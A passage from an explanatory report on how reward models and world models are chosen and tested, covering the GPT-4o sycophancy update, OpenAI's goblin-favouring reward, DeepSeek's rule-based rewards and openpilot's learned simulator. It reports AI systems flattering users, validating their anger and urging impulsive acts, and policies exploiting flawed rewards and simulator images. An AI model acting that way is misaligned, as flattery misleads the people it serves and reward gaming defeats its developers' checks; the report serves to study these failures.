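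One experiment compared two neural networks with two much simpler models. Each simple model finds the three moments in the recordings most similar to the current one and continues from what happened after one of them. Each of the four models generated 30,000 steps of sensor data, starting from the same moment as a held-out recording. The neural networks' predictions tended to break down after about 50 to 100 steps and were of little use for choosing a learning rate. The simple models generally ranked the learning rates correctly for the three sensors tested.

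The simple models performed well because their predictions stay within the recorded data. This is also a weakness for safety work, because they cannot predict a kind of accident absent from the recordings. A model built from a year of data was not clearly better than one built from a week. When conditions at the plant changed, the simple model showed that the system would need to adapt, but not by how much in a particular month. The system only predicted readings and never controlled the plant, so the study did not test what happens when a policy exploits a model's errors.

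### Judging a world model by its decisions

Many recent world models generate video, and developers often judge them by how realistic the video looks. Yu and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test for a model that will guide a robot. They cite WorldArena, a benchmark on which the models with the best-looking video were not necessarily the most useful for control.

They recommend that developers first state the tasks, policies, actions, time span and kind of decision that the model is for, then choose tests that match that use. Realistic video is the weakest evidence. A stronger test is whether changing an action changes the prediction correctly, and a still stronger one is whether the model ranks policies in the order of their actual performance. The most direct test is whether using the model improves decisions.

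They also recommend reporting the exploitability gap:

predicted reward of the policy optimized on the model − its real reward.

Yu and colleagues reviewed about forty studies of world models for uses such as planning and policy training. They found that essentially none reported the gap between what a planner expects and what it gets, which is 150 if it expects 200 and gets 50. They based this count on the measurements they had listed for each study, not on a full audit.

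A small gap is not enough, however, because a model can correctly predict that its planner will do badly. The lunar-lander study also suggests that the gap would miss some collapses. In the most severe collapse, the planner's predicted reward near the ground doubled while its real reward there fell to −17. But when Smolyanskiy and Shock compared three collapsing runs with similar healthy ones, the collapsing planners were no more optimistic. Developers therefore also need to measure the real reward, as Yu and colleagues recommend.

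### Model size and toy tasks

None of these studies varied a world model's size and measured how often planning failed. Smolyanskiy and Shock trained some models with half the internal memory, but compared them only on the observability measure. Larger reward models were safer in the gold-reward experiments, but it is unclear whether larger world models would be too. A larger world model might better predict the unusual situations that arise in planning, or it might fit the recorded flights more closely without predicting anything else better.

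The tasks are also very simple. The lander's state is eight numbers, all visible, and there are only four commands. Even a policy that imitated the successful human flights, without a world model, scored 186 on 20 landings, about as well as the planner in the first run. The rate of collapse may also differ on other tasks. With the same eight seeds, no run collapsed on Reacher, where a simulated arm moves to a target.

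Toy tasks can prove that a good validation score does not guarantee good planning, but they cannot show how often such a score will mislead developers of larger systems. The reward in these tasks is also assumed to be correct, so they leave out mistakes about what people want. No one in these experiments has to approve a plan or understand a prediction, so they provide no direct evidence about human oversight.

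A crash in a simulator harms no one, so researchers can let a bad planner fail thousands of times. In a hospital or a chemical plant, even 20 trials might be unacceptable, and they would reveal little about rare disasters. If a policy causes a disaster in 1 percent of episodes, there is an 82 percent chance that 20 trials will include none. Researchers would need about 300 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

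## What deployed systems show

Most public information about how companies choose reward models and world models for their products comes from the companies themselves. Their accounts can show that a failure known from experiments also happens in a product with millions of users, but not how common such failures are, because developers decide what to publish and may never notice some failures. The accounts also rarely establish a cause, since that takes a second training run that differs in only one respect.

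### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

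OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. OpenAI also decides how much weight to give each signal, which is a form of model selection because each set of weights defines a different reward function.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

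OpenAI's account does not give the weights, but invented numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. The primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal gets 30 percent of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.68 to 0.62. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64, even though the primary signal still has most of the weight.

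The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose the frank answer leads the flattering one by 0.25, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.1. Any one change leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.15, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05. OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it, but none of those tests tracked sycophancy.

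### Why the tests did not stop the release

| Check | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | fixed tests of math, coding, chat and personality | generally good |
| A/B test | reactions of a small number of users, such as thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage | users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | how the model behaves in conversation | some said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
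| Sycophancy evaluation | whether the model is too agreeable | none in the release process |

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because users who tried it had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, argues that the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. That seems right in hindsight. But OpenAI does not say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If this happens often, such doubts are a weak reason to cancel a release, though still a good reason to run another test.

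The A/B test was also less independent of the training than it looked. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the metrics it uses in these tests, and it had just trained the model partly on that feedback. A good result was therefore likely even if the update pleased people more without serving them better, much as a proxy score keeps rising during overoptimization.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday, it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

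OpenAI then announced several changes to its release rules:

- Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good.
- The release process will include evaluations of sycophancy.
- Spot checks by people will count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who agree to give direct feedback.
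- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain the known limitations of each one.

### The reward and the release were separate choices

OpenAI chose a mix of reward signals that apparently made the model more sycophantic, and then released that model. A sycophancy test would have directly helped OpenAI decide whether to release it. The test would have helped OpenAI choose the mix only if OpenAI had used it to compare models trained with different mixes.

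Such a test could present the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and count how often the model's verdict changes. Suppose the verdict changes in 10 percent of 500 cases with the old model and in 20 percent with the new one. The standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI would then have had a definite result to weigh against the A/B test.

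A test like this covers only the kinds of sycophancy someone thought to include. Testing a model on business plans, for example, would not show whether it fuels people's anger. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related issues such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not yet made this work part of its release process.

The thumbs signal also depended on a human model in which people approve of answers that are good for them. Someone may click thumbs-up when ChatGPT praises an impulsive decision, then regret the decision a month later. OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

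### What OpenAI observed and what it inferred

OpenAI knows directly that it added the thumbs signal, what its tests measured and what its testers reported, but its explanation of the cause is an inference. Its "early assessment" is that the changes in combination "may have played a part", and it says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happens broadly.

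The explanation is plausible and fits what researchers have found about overoptimization, but OpenAI's post reports no comparison run. Retraining without the thumbs signal would show whether that signal mattered. Testing the claim that the three changes caused the harm together would require training all eight combinations of them. Each combination would ideally be trained several times, because chance differences between runs can matter a great deal, as they did for the lunar lander.

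The episode is almost no evidence of how often such failures happen. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. If the April update was one of the five and the only failure, the observed rate is one in five, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 72 percent. This calculation also assumes that OpenAI noticed every failure.

### A reward that favored goblins

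OpenAI later published better evidence about another faulty reward. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports the company's investigation into why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1.

Most of the goblin mentions were in responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". These made up only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

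OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion without that personality as with it.

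OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop helped the creature metaphors spread. The reward made them more common, some outputs containing them became examples for later training, and the model learned the habit from those examples too. OpenAI found many such examples in the training data for GPT-5.5.

This is stronger evidence than OpenAI gave about sycophancy, because comparing scores within the same task shows directly which outputs the reward scored higher. The comparison does not show how much of the habit the reward caused. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful, which the reward was meant to encourage, and OpenAI does not report retraining a model without that reward.

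OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it also had the habit of mentioning creatures, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it in Codex, its coding tool. Removing a bad reward signal may therefore not be enough if its effects are already in the data. Mentions of goblins were easy to find by searching for the word, which would not work for sycophancy.

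### Why DeepSeek used rules for reasoning

Some developers avoid learned reward models wherever a rule can check the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek says it does this because rules are harder to manipulate (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used the same approach to train a model to reason. They checked math problems by comparing the final answer with the known one, and coding problems by running the program on test cases. A separate rule rewarded the correct format.

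Guo and colleagues rejected neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had observed that policies exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning. They add that retraining the reward models would take a lot of computation and complicate training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with only rule-based rewards, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024, a math competition. This shows that rules can work very well for such tasks, but it doesn't show how well a learned reward model would have done in the same run.

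A rule of this kind is a very simple reward model with no learned parameters. It leaves a policy fewer errors to exploit, but it can still have gaps. For example, if the test cases never include an empty file, a program that crashes on empty files earns the full reward.

No simple rule can grade an essay, so Guo and colleagues used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. They trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomized, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also kept the overall lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar, so that the reward model would not learn to favor long answers. These precautions are sensible, but they cannot remove errors that DeepSeek-V3 makes consistently.

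When Guo and colleagues trained with the helpfulness model, its reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. They therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. Over that stage, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. The Codeforces rating also rose, from 1,746 to 2,029, probably because the rule-based rewards for reasoning continued throughout.

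The drop in the Codeforces score is good evidence that the helpfulness reward can damage reasoning. It is weaker evidence about helpfulness itself, because the reward model had learned only from non-reasoning questions, and a lower programming score does not show that people would have liked the chat answers less.

Guo and colleagues did make a comparison run for one other reward. Their model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so they rewarded it for the share of words in the intended language. They trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, with and without this reward. The reward kept the language consistent, whereas the mixing gradually got worse without it. Math performance was about the same with the reward, and coding was slightly worse. They kept the reward because it made the output more readable, knowing roughly how much performance they would give up.

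The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes how researchers at Alibaba tested their reward model on RewardBench, Preference Proxy Evaluations and two other benchmarks. After repeated experiments, they concluded that a higher benchmark score does not necessarily lead to a better policy after training, which agrees with the correlation studies. They also warn that tuning a reward model to one benchmark can make it worse on others. Their remedy is to use a wider range of benchmarks, which should help with the tuning problem.

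### Replacing a hand-coded driving simulator

Comma.ai makes openpilot, driver-assistance software that can steer a car and control its speed. *openpilot 0.11* (2026) describes replacing a hand-coded simulator with a learned world model for training the driving policy. As far as the company knows, this was the first robotics system shipped to real users after training entirely in a learned simulation.

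The old simulator could simulate only small changes in speed, so policies trained in it had few examples of speeding up or slowing down to a sensible speed and did not reliably drive at reasonable speeds on highways. Policies also learned to exploit flaws in the simulated images, which the company could prevent only by writing more rules for the simulator or by restricting what the policies could represent.

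The new world model has 2 billion parameters and learned from 2.5 million minutes of driving video. The company introduced it in stages:

1. In *openpilot 0.10* (2025), a world model replaced the hand-tuned planner that had supplied the correct actions during training. The old simulator still supplied the images. The company also trained a policy on images compressed in the way the new simulator would require, and found that the lost detail did not make the policy worse.
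2. In *openpilot 0.10.3*, it changed the random disturbances that it adds during training so that each simulation starts without any. Training in the world model required this.
3. In version 0.11, the world model supplied both the images and the correct actions.

Changing one part at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. The company also instructed the world model to move the car one meter to the left or right, and compared the result with that of the old simulator, which makes such movements exactly. This comparison tests whether a change of action has the right effect. By Yu and colleagues' standards, it is better evidence than the company's finding that image quality improved with more data and more parameters.

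In a simulated test on an empty highway, the new policy settled more confidently on an appropriate speed. Users of an early test version also came to prefer having the learned policy control speed rather than openpilot's conventional cruise control. This suggests that driving improved, but people who install test versions are probably unusual drivers. Their preference also does not measure safety, just as a thumbs-up does not show that an answer was good advice.

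The company also claims that a policy will not cheat as long as it is smaller than the simulator. This is doubtful as a general rule, because exploiting an error may take very little capacity. If a simulator let cars pass through guardrails, a tiny policy could learn to drive through them. A better reason to expect less cheating is that openpilot's policy learns to copy actions the world model suggests, instead of searching for whatever earns the most reward. However, it can also copy the world model's mistakes.

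Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, chose its world model partly to cover rare events. According to Waymo (2026), most driving simulators learn only from the road data that their developers collect, which limits the range of events they learn from. Waymo wanted one with broader knowledge of the world, and its engineers can now create unusual scenes with simple written instructions. This addresses a weakness of the simple models at the water-treatment plant, which could not predict a kind of accident missing from their recordings. But a developer has few recordings of rare events to check a simulation against, and a convincing video of a truck losing its load does not show that a real load would fall the same way.
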